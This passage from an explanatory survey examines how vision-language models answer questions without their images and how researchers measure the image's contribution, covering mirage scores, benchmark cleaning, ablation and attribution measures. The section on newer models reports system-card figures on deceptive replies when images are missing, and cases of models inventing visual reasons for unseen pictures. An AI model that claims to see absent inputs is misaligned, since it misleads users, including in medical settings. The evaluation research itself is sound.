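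| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

If some MicroVQA questions have fewer options, the corrected ratios are a little lower. With four options throughout, GPT-5.1's would be 51%.

Gemini 3 Pro's figures don't fit one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that for every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded what the images added, which means every raw ratio was above 50%. But according to the counts in the table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and they added 39.9 points. The counts may come from different runs than those behind the claim.

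The claim would be weak even if it held everywhere, because random guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no test and a perfect model can score only 50 points higher.

### Where the rest of the score comes from

All nine blind scores are still well above chance, so the text helped the models. Medical questions often describe the patient, and a model can use that description, along with how common each disease is, to rule out several options. Some models' training data may also have included the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns linking that benchmark's questions to their answers.

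Asadi and colleagues showed how far such patterns can take a model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the images removed. ReXVQA is a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, released after Qwen2.5-3B. On test questions held back from training, this "super-guesser" beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing findings in X-rays it couldn't see.

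We can learn a lot about ReXVQA from this result, but much less about the models that the super-guesser beat. The super-guesser learned which options tend to be right in this collection, much as a program could once score well by answering "tennis" to every question about sport. The radiologists had no such training, and the experiment doesn't show that the vision-language models did either, so the models' scores may depend more on the images than the super-guesser's score suggests.

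Guessing among answer options doesn't fully explain accuracy without the image, because models can also do well on free-form questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on one set of free-form questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero without images on another task, which the researchers had built so that the answer depended on the picture. Accuracy without images therefore varies with the questions at least as much as with the model.

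### Telling the model to guess

In the blind runs above, the prompts still asked for an answer based on the image. Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1, telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

They infer that the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise, it behaves as if it had an image, and this somehow lets it use patterns that it doesn't use when guessing.

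A drop in 23 of 30 subjects is unlikely to be chance, but a longer and partly contradictory prompt may have caused it. The note also asked the model to write down its reason, and it came after instructions to use the image. The comparison covers only one model. Whatever the cause, test builders who tell models that no image is available, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* does, may overlook questions that the same models would answer correctly if they weren't told this.

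### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers the questions without the images. The testers delete every question that at least one model got right, then run all the models on the rest with images. The researchers say none of the models could answer these remaining questions without visual input.

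But a model can get a question right by luck, and B-Clean gives luck several chances. If three models guess at random among five options, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The method would delete the other 49% of questions even if the text contained no clues. With four options, it would delete 58%. The table compares this with the share that Asadi and colleagues actually deleted when they applied the method to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro:

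| Benchmark | Deleted | Expected from random guessing | Expected if blind successes were unrelated | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% | 240 of 1,042 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 514 of 2,000 |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% | 428 of 1,730 |

The models found more right answers than random guessing would, as their blind scores also show. The fourth column uses those scores to estimate the share of questions B-Clean would delete, assuming that one model's success on a question makes another's no more likely. On MicroVQA, the estimate is within two points of the actual share. If the text of certain questions gave the answer away to any capable model, the three models should have succeeded on many of the same questions, and B-Clean would have deleted far fewer. On the other two benchmarks, the successes overlapped more.

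Repeating the blind run helps separate lucky guesses from answers based on clues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks about images and videos three times each with the media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. If each task were a coin flip, a guesser would be seven times as likely to pass at least once as to pass all three times, so luck alone would have produced about 10 consistent passes among the 67. One question asked on which side of a player a puck had gone through. The model correctly answered "left" in one of its three blind runs, but was wrong in all three attempts with the video. B-Clean, which runs each model only once, would delete that question.

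It also deletes more questions as more models join the comparison. With ten models guessing at random among five options, it would delete 89% of any benchmark. Some deleted questions are good tests of vision for the models that couldn't answer them without the image. GPT-5.1 got about 604 of the 802 deleted MicroVQA questions right with images but only 456 without, so it was right on at least 148 of them only when it had the image. The method deleted these questions because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

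### What the remaining questions measure

These are the accuracies with images before and after the cleaning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

On the MicroVQA questions that B-Clean kept, the two Gemini models did about as well as random guessing. GPT-5.1 did worse, getting 37 of 240 questions right when guessing would average 48. Guessing would score this low about one time in 20, so the shortfall could be luck, but the way B-Clean selects questions makes a low score likely.

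If a model ignores images and always gives the answer that the text suggests, B-Clean deletes every question it gets right, so the model scores exactly zero on the rest. A model that looks at the image but still leans towards its blind answer will score above zero, but possibly below chance. Compared with a neutral sample of questions that need vision, the remaining questions therefore over-represent those whose text points to a wrong option. This makes them more like the five-legged dog case, where the prior conflicts with the picture. Questions with a wrong official answer also tend to remain, because a model that reasons well from the text won't give that answer.

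So the fall from 61.5% to 15.4% doesn't mean that three quarters of GPT-5.1's apparent vision was fake. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend using them to compare the models tested. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were swaps between second and third place. The final gaps were 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro, or about five of 428 questions, and 2.0 points on the other benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks both before and after.

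Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro stayed the same after the questions were deleted, which is puzzling. It implies that the model got about 884 of the 1,302 deleted questions right with images, just 26 more than without them, and did equally well on the supposedly harder questions that remained. One possible explanation is that the full score came from the harder ten-option version of the test and the other scores from the four-option version. In that case, the MMMU-Pro ratios in the earlier table would be too high.

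### A question that doesn't need the image, or a model that doesn't use it?

A blind run shows that a model can answer a question without the image, but not that it ignored the image when it had one. For the 456 MicroVQA questions that GPT-5.1 got right blind, its answers with the image could have come from the text, the image or both.

*NepOOC-M* (2026) illustrates the difference with small classifiers that judge whether a caption misrepresents its picture. One of them scored 94.65 out of 100 with the text alone and 94.56 with text and image. A classifier that used both sources when it had them could also get these scores. But when the researchers gave the trained classifier wrong or black pictures, at most one of its 228 answers changed in any run, which shows that it ignored the image.

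Blind runs can also make a model look more dependent on the image than it is, because a question can require the image even if the model ignores the relevant part of it. A model asked how many legs an animal has, without a picture, will probably say "four". If the missing picture shows a five-legged dog, that answer is wrong, so any blind filter will classify the question as one that needs the image. Yet the models Vo and colleagues tested nearly always gave the usual number even when shown the edited animals.

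Asadi and colleagues suggest that a system isn't grounding its answers in images if the answers have much the same distribution with and without them, though they don't claim that models never use images. This inference can be wrong. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show a fracture. A model that says "yes" at random half the time without the images, and answers correctly every time with them, says "yes" half the time in both cases. A tester has to compare the answers image by image, and even then an answer may stay the same because the image supports the answer the model would have given without it.

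### Are there two kinds of mirage?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside a model while it has the image. They propose that two failures cause mirages. In textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores visual information. With a spurious image, the model builds an internal representation of things that aren't in the picture and answers as if it had seen them. Better-written questions could prevent textual bias, but probably not spurious images.

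They compared each model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out unclear cases.

To keep the topic from revealing the label, they had a language model reword each question four times. They then looked for questions where some wordings led to a mirage-like reply and others to a non-mirage-like one, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. These are the results for two open models on class-balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%:

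| Model and information used | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, activity with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words of the reply | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, activity with the image minus activity without | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, activity with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, words of the reply | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
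| Qwen3-VL 32B, activity with the image minus activity without | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The highest figures are in the rows that subtract one run from the other, and they are the least surprising. The label depends on whether the model said in the blind run that it lacked an image, and the probe's input includes activity from that same run. The probe may just be detecting that the model was declining to answer.

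The probes that use only internal activity recorded with the image present avoid this problem. They do somewhat better than a classifier that uses the words of the reply, though for Ovis on MedXpertQA the difference is about one point. The rewordings may still matter, because if mentioning "the scan shown here" makes a model more likely to detect that the scan is missing, a probe could pick up that phrase from that activity.

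The label "mirage-like" can also be misleading. If a model reads a normal chest X-ray correctly, but also guesses "normal" in similar words without the image, its reply gets this label even though the reply was grounded in the X-ray. The probe predicts how the model would have behaved without the image, which doesn't show whether the model used the image when it had one.

The case for two failures rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question helps a model towards the right answer:

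Prior Harnessing Index = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

The index averaged 1.20 for Ovis on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and a third less likely on VQA-RAD. The researchers suspect spurious images on VQA-RAD because the text of its questions helped so little. They suspect a mixture of both failures on the other two benchmarks, which would also explain why the probes did worse on them.

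Ben-Levi and colleagues tested this idea by sorting the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions into those a person could answer from the text and those that need the image. If the two groups produced different kinds of mirage, probes trained on one group at a time should have worked better. They did not, and scored only 58 to 61%. The researchers respond that the questions a person can answer from text differ from those a model can. This is plausible, but it leaves the idea without direct support. VQA-RAD's questions may simply be easier for a probe because they are short and cover a single field. The researchers call the two failures a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. Testing the hypothesis would take an intervention, such as suppressing the supposed spurious image and checking whether the answer changes.

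### Newer models and missing images

Before Asadi and colleagues named the problem, developers knew that models make up the contents of missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on requests with the image removed and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI then removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and found that the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3.

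The improvement didn't carry over to every prompt or every later model. GPT-5 was one of the models that produced mirages on Phantom-0. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the rates on CharXiv without images were:

| Instructions about the form of the answer | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which prevent the model from mentioning that a chart is missing. This fits GPT-5.2, whose rate was 35 points lower with lenient instructions. But GPT-5.1 was hardly affected by the same strict instructions, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even with lenient ones. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest overall and still get worse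 at acknowledging that an image is missing.

Newer models show signs of progress, but few comparable figures exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", a category that covers more than images. In the blind runs of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which left out the pictures, GPT-6 Astra still made up visual reasons for some answers, such as that a conductor was too far away for a seated musician to touch.

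Further training can greatly reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) first trained models to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones, and then to decline when the image didn't fit. Across ten base models, the share of mirages among replies to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models also declined some questions that came with the right image.

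They no longer produced any mirages for blank images. The remaining mirages came from images of the right kind that didn't belong to the question, such as a different chest X-ray. A model can recognise a blank image without seeing any detail, but to reject the wrong X-ray it has to compare what the X-ray shows with the details in the question.

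## How can the image's share in an answer be measured?

A blind run shows whether a model can answer without the image. It is harder to find out how much the image contributed to an answer when the model had it. Testers usually remove all or part of the image and measure what changes, a method called modality ablation. They have to decide what to replace the removed part with and how to turn the change into a number, and both decisions affect the result.

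### What to put in the image's place

The common ways of taking evidence away answer different questions:

| What the tester does | What it tests | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no image | Whether the text is enough | The model may decline to answer or invent a picture |
| Sends a grey or black canvas | Whether the answer needs any picture content | The model may conclude that the object isn't there |
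| Adds noise | How clear the picture has to be | The model may never have met such pictures in training |
| Sends another example's image | Whether the answer needs this particular picture | The new picture may support the same answer, or the question may make no sense for it |
| Covers the relevant object | Whether the answer depends on that object | The outline or the surroundings may give the object away |
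| Replaces the relevant object | Whether the answer changes with the object | The edit may leave traces |
| Drops some image tokens | How much of the encoded picture the model needs | The other tokens may carry some of the same information |

Testers sometimes treat a blank image as if it were the same as no image. The paper that introduced MMStar, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), tested most models on text alone but gave two of them a grey image because they didn't work properly without an image.

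The image's measured share can depend heavily on what replaces the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked models for the size of everyday objects in centimetres and counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true size. On one set of photographs, Qwen3.5-397B was right 43.6% of the time with the picture, 30.3% with no image and 1.2% with a grey canvas. The picture therefore added about 13 points compared with no image and about 42 compared with the grey canvas. Perhaps the model treated the grey canvas as a picture that didn't contain the object. Molmo-7B-D, which gave no answers without an image, was right more often with the grey canvas (28.1%) than with the real photographs (21.4%).

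### Covering objects and dropping tokens

Removing only part of an image can show which parts a model needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image tokens before they reached the language model. They mainly used POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. With three quarters of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two other models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted. But without any image, all seven models in the study scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

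The models evidently needed the picture but not most of its tokens. One reason may be that the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens can still contain information about the deleted areas, as Lan and colleagues point out. Another is that checking whether a photograph contains a car takes much less detail than counting a dog's legs.

They also damaged the pictures themselves, which avoids the first problem. Blacking out 75% of the area lowered accuracy on POPE from 94–98% to 76–81%, and mixing in 75% random noise lowered it to 54–75%. The paper describes such losses as small for the amount of damage, but noise lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 96% to 60%, or from 46 points above chance to 10.

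Noise also had a different effect from a missing image. When the models could answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 81% of the noisy pictures but never when it had no picture. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, while most other models rarely chose "unknown" in either case.

For questions whose right answer was "yes", the researchers then covered the object each question asked about. When they blacked out its exact shape, the models still answered "yes" 67 to 94% of the time. When they covered the whole area with a black rectangle, the rate fell to 44 to 84%. Some of these answers are reasonable, because a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a fairer test, and six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of those cases.

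Lan and colleagues also measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They found that covering or replacing the object lowered the log-odds, but many answers stayed "yes" because the log-odds were still above zero.

### When no single cue settles the answer

If a model gives the same answer after the tester covers an object, it may never have used the object, or the rest of the picture may support the same answer. Meivar and colleagues chose object size to reduce this ambiguity. A single photograph doesn't determine an object's size, since a small object nearby can look like a large one further away. A model has to combine imperfect clues, such as the kind of object and what is next to it, so losing one clue is more likely to change its answer.

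They tested 12 open models on 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object and on 331 questions about cluttered scenes whose objects they had measured with a tape measure. They also gave ChatGPT 5.5 the questions without the pictures. It answered 36.9% of the cluttered-scene questions correctly. None of the open models beat that even with the pictures, and the best two scored 30.8%. One person who estimated the sizes from the photographs scored 39.3%. On the larger set, ChatGPT scored 32.4%, and only the two largest Qwen models beat it.

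ChatGPT 5.5 may have learned more about the usual sizes of things than the open models did, so this comparison doesn't show how much the open models used the pictures. The six-point gap is only about 20 questions. Comparing each model's accuracy with and without the picture is more informative. On the cluttered scenes, the picture raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy from 20.8% to 30.8% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 24.8% to 30.8%. LLaVA-v1.6 did no better with the picture than without it.

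Editing the photographs showed what the images contributed to the answers. When everything except the object in question was grey, Qwen3-VL-235B was right 33.0% of the time, slightly more often than with the full scene. When only a random patch of equal area was visible, it scored 17.0%. When only a different object from the same photograph was visible, it scored 11.1%, well below its 20.8% without any image. The wrong object misled the model, so it was clearly using the image. Eight of the 12 models did reliably worse with the wrong object.

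Enlarging the cut-out object by 40% left the typical estimate unchanged in all 12 models. Meivar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't read size off the image. But keeping the same estimate is reasonable here, because an object on a plain grey background could look larger just because the camera was closer. Warping the whole picture as a distorting lens would, which disturbs perspective, reliably worsened only one model's estimates. This is better evidence that most of the models make little use of perspective.

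### Subtracting one accuracy from another

The simplest measures compare accuracy before and after the image is gone. The MMStar paper defines two:

multimodal gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

multimodal leakage = accuracy without images − accuracy of the original language model (or zero, if this is negative)

The second formula, for leakage, takes a vision-language model's score without images and subtracts the score of the text-only model it was built on. If training on pictures raised the score without them, the researchers suspect that some test questions were in the training data. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, with the images and 43.6% without them. Mixtral, the language model it was built on, scored 25.7%. The gain is therefore 1.2 percentage points and the leakage is 17.9.

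But the extra training may also have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions instead of refusing them. Mixtral's own score rose to 35.1% when the researchers put two solved examples in the prompt to reduce refusals and standardise the answer format. With that score as the baseline, the leakage falls to 8.5 points, so about half of the original figure may not come from leaked questions.

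Gain is calculated from the same two accuracies as the mirage score, which divides one by the other. It also depends on how often a model can guess correctly. Singla and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using open-ended questions. For each of 540 images, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions. Three drew on an existing question about the image or on simpler questions about its details, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the images raised the accuracy of six open models by 16 to 45 points.

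The results are good evidence that the questions need the images, but weak evidence of which model uses images most. All the scores without images were below 10%, so the gain from adding the image is nearly the same as ordinary accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest gain because it got the most questions right. On the questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 10.0% with the image and 3.0% without it. Its 7-point gain could mean that it hardly used the image, or that it used the image heavily and misread it.

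A model that refuses to answer without a picture also gets a larger gain than one that sometimes guesses correctly, even if both use the picture equally well.

### Shuffling the images

Instead of removing the images, a tester can swap them between questions. Every picture is then a normal one, even if it doesn't fit the question. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, proposed this measure:

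perceptual score = (accuracy with the right images − accuracy with shuffled images) / Z

Z, which makes scores comparable, is either the model's own accuracy or the gap between a perfect score and the score for always giving the most common answer. For LXMERT, a small model from 2019, shuffling the images lowered accuracy on the balanced VQA dataset from 69.0% to 36.5%, a drop of 32.5 points, or 47% of its original accuracy. Shuffling the questions instead lowered accuracy by 41.6 points, or 60% of the original. The two percentages add up to 107%, so they aren't shares of a whole. If a question needs both the image and the text, shuffling either one makes the model get it wrong, so the question counts toward both percentages.

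The measure revealed a weakness in CSS, a training method meant to make models rely less on language priors. The CSS model had the highest accuracy of those Gat and colleagues tested on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. But shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 83.1% to 82.5%. The extra training examples made by CSS had changed how often each answer occurred. When Gat and colleagues trained another model on the same mix of answers, without altering any pictures or questions, it did almost as well overall, so most of the apparent progress came from the changed answer frequencies.

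A replacement picture can also support the right answer by chance. If half of them do, a model that reads every picture perfectly will still score 50% after shuffling, so its perceptual score will be only 50%. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps between examples with the same answer and swaps between those with different answers can have opposite effects, which cancel out in the average. It proposes scoring them separately.

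### Combining the inputs or only adding them

A model can use both the picture and the question without relating one to the other. It might treat them as two separate votes, for example by saying "yes" more often to certain questions and also more often for certain pictures. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this with a method called EMAP. They run the model on every combination of question and picture in a test set and calculate what it would say if the two votes simply added up:

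additive score = average score for this question over all pictures + average score for this picture over all questions − average score over all combinations

They then compare the additive scores' accuracy with the model's own. Suppose the test has a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat, and the questions "Is this a dog?" and "Is this a cat?" A good model gives "yes" a score of +1 when the question fits the picture and −1 when it doesn't. Its scores then average zero for each question and for each picture, so the additive scores are all zero and do no better than guessing. Since the model itself answers correctly, it must have related the question to the picture.

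On the balanced VQA dataset, EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4%. But on six of seven other tasks, such as predicting the popularity or sentiment of social media posts, the scores under EMAP nearly matched the originals. On several of these tasks, a complex model had beaten a simple additive one, which many researchers would have taken as proof that the complex model was combining text and image.

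EMAP measures whether the inputs interact, not how much the image matters. A model that ignores the image keeps the same scores under EMAP, and so does a model that ignores the question. If every question in a test of animal pictures is "How many legs does this animal have?", the additive scores are the same as the original ones, even for a model that counts every leg. EMAP would therefore be useless on such a test. It was also designed for models that score a fixed list of answers, and a test of 500 examples takes 250,000 runs.

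Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, goes further by dividing the information about an answer into four parts: what comes only from the question, what comes only from the picture, what either one provides, and what only the two together provide. For an ordinary dog, "four" is available from either source, so removing the picture changes nothing. In the example with the dog and the cat, all the information comes from the question and picture together. The main difficulty is that theorists disagree on how to measure the information that both sources share.

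### Dividing the credit among tokens

Measures based on accuracy miss any effect that doesn't change whether the answer is right. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) therefore measures changes in the model's output score, for right and wrong answers alike. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Here the members are the words of the text and the patches of the image. The tester hides all of them and reveals them one at a time. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change in the output when that patch appears, taken over every possible order. The image's share is then:

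image share = sum of the sizes of the image's Shapley values / sum of the sizes of all Shapley values

When judging whether a caption matched its photograph, LXMERT relied more on the image (a 64.5% share), CLIP relied on image and text about equally (49.7% image), and a version of ALBEF relied more on the text (36.6% image). On visual questions, LXMERT's image share was 48.5%. Parcalabescu and Frank contrast this balance with the perceptual score, by which LXMERT relies more on text. But the disagreement is small, since converting the two perceptual scores into a share gives 32.5 / (32.5 + 41.6), or 44% for the image.

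The formula uses the size of each effect but not its direction. If a dog's head makes "four" more likely and its fifth leg makes "five" more likely, both add to the image's share, so the share can be high with either answer. In one experiment, LXMERT had to choose a caption with the right number of objects over one with a wrong number. When the wrong captions used small numbers, which models tend to favour, its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its image share barely moved, from 52.7% to 53.6%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, but it also means that the share doesn't show whether the model counted correctly.

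The result also depends on some practical choices. Hidden patches are blank, so most of the test images are patchy and unfamiliar to the model. Cutting one patch into two can raise the image's share if one half supports the answer and the other counts against it. The researchers limited this problem by using about as many patches as words, usually 16. Trying every combination of 40 tokens would take about a trillion runs, so they sampled about 80 combinations.

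### Separating direct from indirect effects

*Counterfactual VQA* (2020) treats the problem as one of cause and effect. A question can influence the answer directly, as when the word "dog" suggests "four", or indirectly, by telling the model what to look for in the picture. If the model's score for an answer is Z, the split is:

total effect = Z(question and image) − Z(neither)

direct effect of the question = Z(question alone) − Z(neither)

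remainder = total effect − direct effect = Z(question and image) − Z(question alone)

The direct effect represents the language prior. The method subtracts it and chooses an answer by the remainder. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes the models this method was designed for as calculating separate scores from the question, the image and the two combined. Current vision-language models have no separate score for the question, but a blind run can provide a substitute. In log-odds, the remainder then equals the unweighted image evidence in Barua and colleagues' rule.

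For the invented five-legged dog from the first section, the remainder favours "five", so the method corrects the answer. But it would also give "five" for a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog whose shadow looks a little like a fifth leg, because subtracting the whole prior removes the expectation of four legs even when that expectation is sensible.

### Four answers and two measures

The table gives invented scores for a model answering four questions. Each score is the log-odds of the right answer over its main competitor, so the model is right when the score is positive. Every score is zero when the model is given neither the question nor the image, and the image has the same effect with or without the question, so the Shapley values can be read from the table. The last column treats the question and the image as one item each.

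| Question and picture | Question alone | Effect of image | Both | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs does this dog have? (four) | +5 | +1 | +6 | 17% |
| How many legs does this dog have? (five) | −5 | +4 | −1 | 44% |
| What colour is this banana? (green) | −2 | +5 | +3 | 71% |
| How many people are at this table? (two, and a mirror) | +2 | −3 | −1 | 60% |

The model gets two of the four right without the images and two right with them, so the multimodal gain is zero. The average image share is 48%. A reader might conclude from the gain alone that the model ignores the images, or from the share alone that it relies on images and text about equally.

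Neither number shows how much the image affected each answer. The image corrected the answer about the banana but made the one about the table wrong, because the model counted a reflection as a third person. These two changes cancel out in the gain. The image also nearly corrected the answer about the five-legged dog, but accuracy doesn't reflect this because the answer was still wrong. The shares range from 17% to 71%, and the second highest is for a mistake that the image caused. Shares also vary in real measurements. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, the standard deviation between examples was about 12 points, so a model's average share is a poor estimate of the share for any one answer.

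The image share can mislead even for a single answer. If the question about the five-legged dog had said "this animal", the share could be very high just because the model needed the picture to recognise the dog, even if it never counted the legs.

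## Do reasoning, instructions or closer views help?

Testing any remedy for these errors also helps show what causes them, as the solved examples, blurring and cropping described earlier did. If a small change to the prompt gets a model to count a dog's fifth leg, the picture was clear enough and something else caused the error. The effects of instructions, reasoning, closer views, and changes to decoding or training can be interpreted the same way.

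### Instructions and warnings

Vo and colleagues told their five main models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image, which raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 18.9%. Asking the models instead to double-check after they had answered raised it to 19.8%. On the animal pictures, they also told models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and give the total. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, and 93% of the answers still gave the usual number of legs.

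A much smaller change in wording had a large effect on the two Molmo models, which were trained to mark objects by position. Changing the start of the question from "How many" to "Count the" raised how often they marked positions from 39% to 63%, and their accuracy from 29% to 45%. The same change raised the accuracy of the five main models by only 1.2 points. An instruction to count seems to help most when it triggers a procedure the model has already learned.

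Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models, "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic," and told them to count only what was visible. Average accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and the prior-following rate fell by 4.8 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

This warning should change what a sensible observer expects. In the earlier blurred-photograph example, the prior odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of four legs, and the photograph favoured five by only 20 to 1. An observer who takes the warning to mean that one dog in ten has an extra leg starts at 9 to 1 instead. With the same photograph, the odds then favour five legs by about 2 to 1. The modest gain therefore suggests either that the models barely changed their expectations or that they had little evidence of the extra parts.

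People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it. Alzahrani and colleagues take this to mean that people count from the image without needing the warning. But the entry trial described earlier included edited pictures, so the group without the warning also had good reason to expect unusual counts. That group's score was also too high to leave much room for improvement.

### Reasoning before the answer

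Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vo and colleagues sorted the replies of Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini by the length of this reasoning. Accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40% and then fell, while the prior-following rate kept falling. They conclude that thinking helps up to a point, after which "overthinking" does harm.

However, the models chose how long to reason, so the length may reflect the kind of question. If a model wrote 100 words about every animal and was never right, 1,000 words about every chessboard and was right half the time, and 10,000 words about every Go board and was never right, its accuracy would rise and then fall with length even if extra reasoning had no effect on any single question. The real test also mixed subjects of differing difficulty, with the three models averaging 41% on chess and xiangqi pieces but 1.2% on animals. The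 group of longest replies was also small, with only 13 from o4-mini and one from o3.

o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Skipping reasoning is efficient when the image shows an ordinary dog, but the model can't identify a dog that needs a closer look unless it has already detected something odd.

A fairer test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Alzahrani and colleagues did this with four open models, one small and one large from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With reasoning on, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 3.8 points with answer options and by 4.6 without them. Some of this gain may be noise, because they ran the reasoning version once, with random sampling, while the baseline always used the most likely word.

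An early mistake would explain the small gain. A model that begins by describing "a normal walking dog", as Qwen3.8-27B did with the five-legged wolf, can reason at length from that description without correcting it.

### Letting a model zoom in

Some models can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while they reason. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini in the ChatGPT interface, where it could do this by running code, with the same model without tools. On the largest version of each picture, accuracy was 25.1% with tools and 23.2% without. The model used its tools on only 29.66% of questions, averaged over the seven kinds of picture.

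When o4-mini did use its tools, it was right 52% of the time, so Vo and colleagues conclude that the tools work well but o4-mini uses them too rarely. The results on chess and xiangqi pieces cast doubt on this. On those questions, o4-mini was right 75% of the time when it used tools, but its overall accuracy with tools available was 51%, slightly below the 53% it reached without them. It may have used tools mostly on questions it could have answered anyway.

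Zooming in rarely helped the model with the animal questions. It used tools on 72 of the 182 questions and got six of those right, its only correct answers about animals. In 57 of the 72 cases it still gave the usual number of legs, so failing to use the tools can't be the main reason it miscounted.

### Supplying the closer view

A tester can supply the enlarged view instead of leaving that choice to the model. Sun and colleagues did this with PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark that provides crops and zoom panels of the altered part of each picture. They added no labels or arrows that might reveal the answer, and they kept the questions the same, including the opening statement of the usual fact. In a separate test, they showed the model the original and edited pictures together, without saying which was which, and asked it to compare them.

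The table gives changes in percentage points compared with the edited picture alone. The closer view is the crop or the zoom, whichever gave the model higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't list the change in other answers for the paired pictures, but it follows from the other two changes because the three shares add up to 100%.

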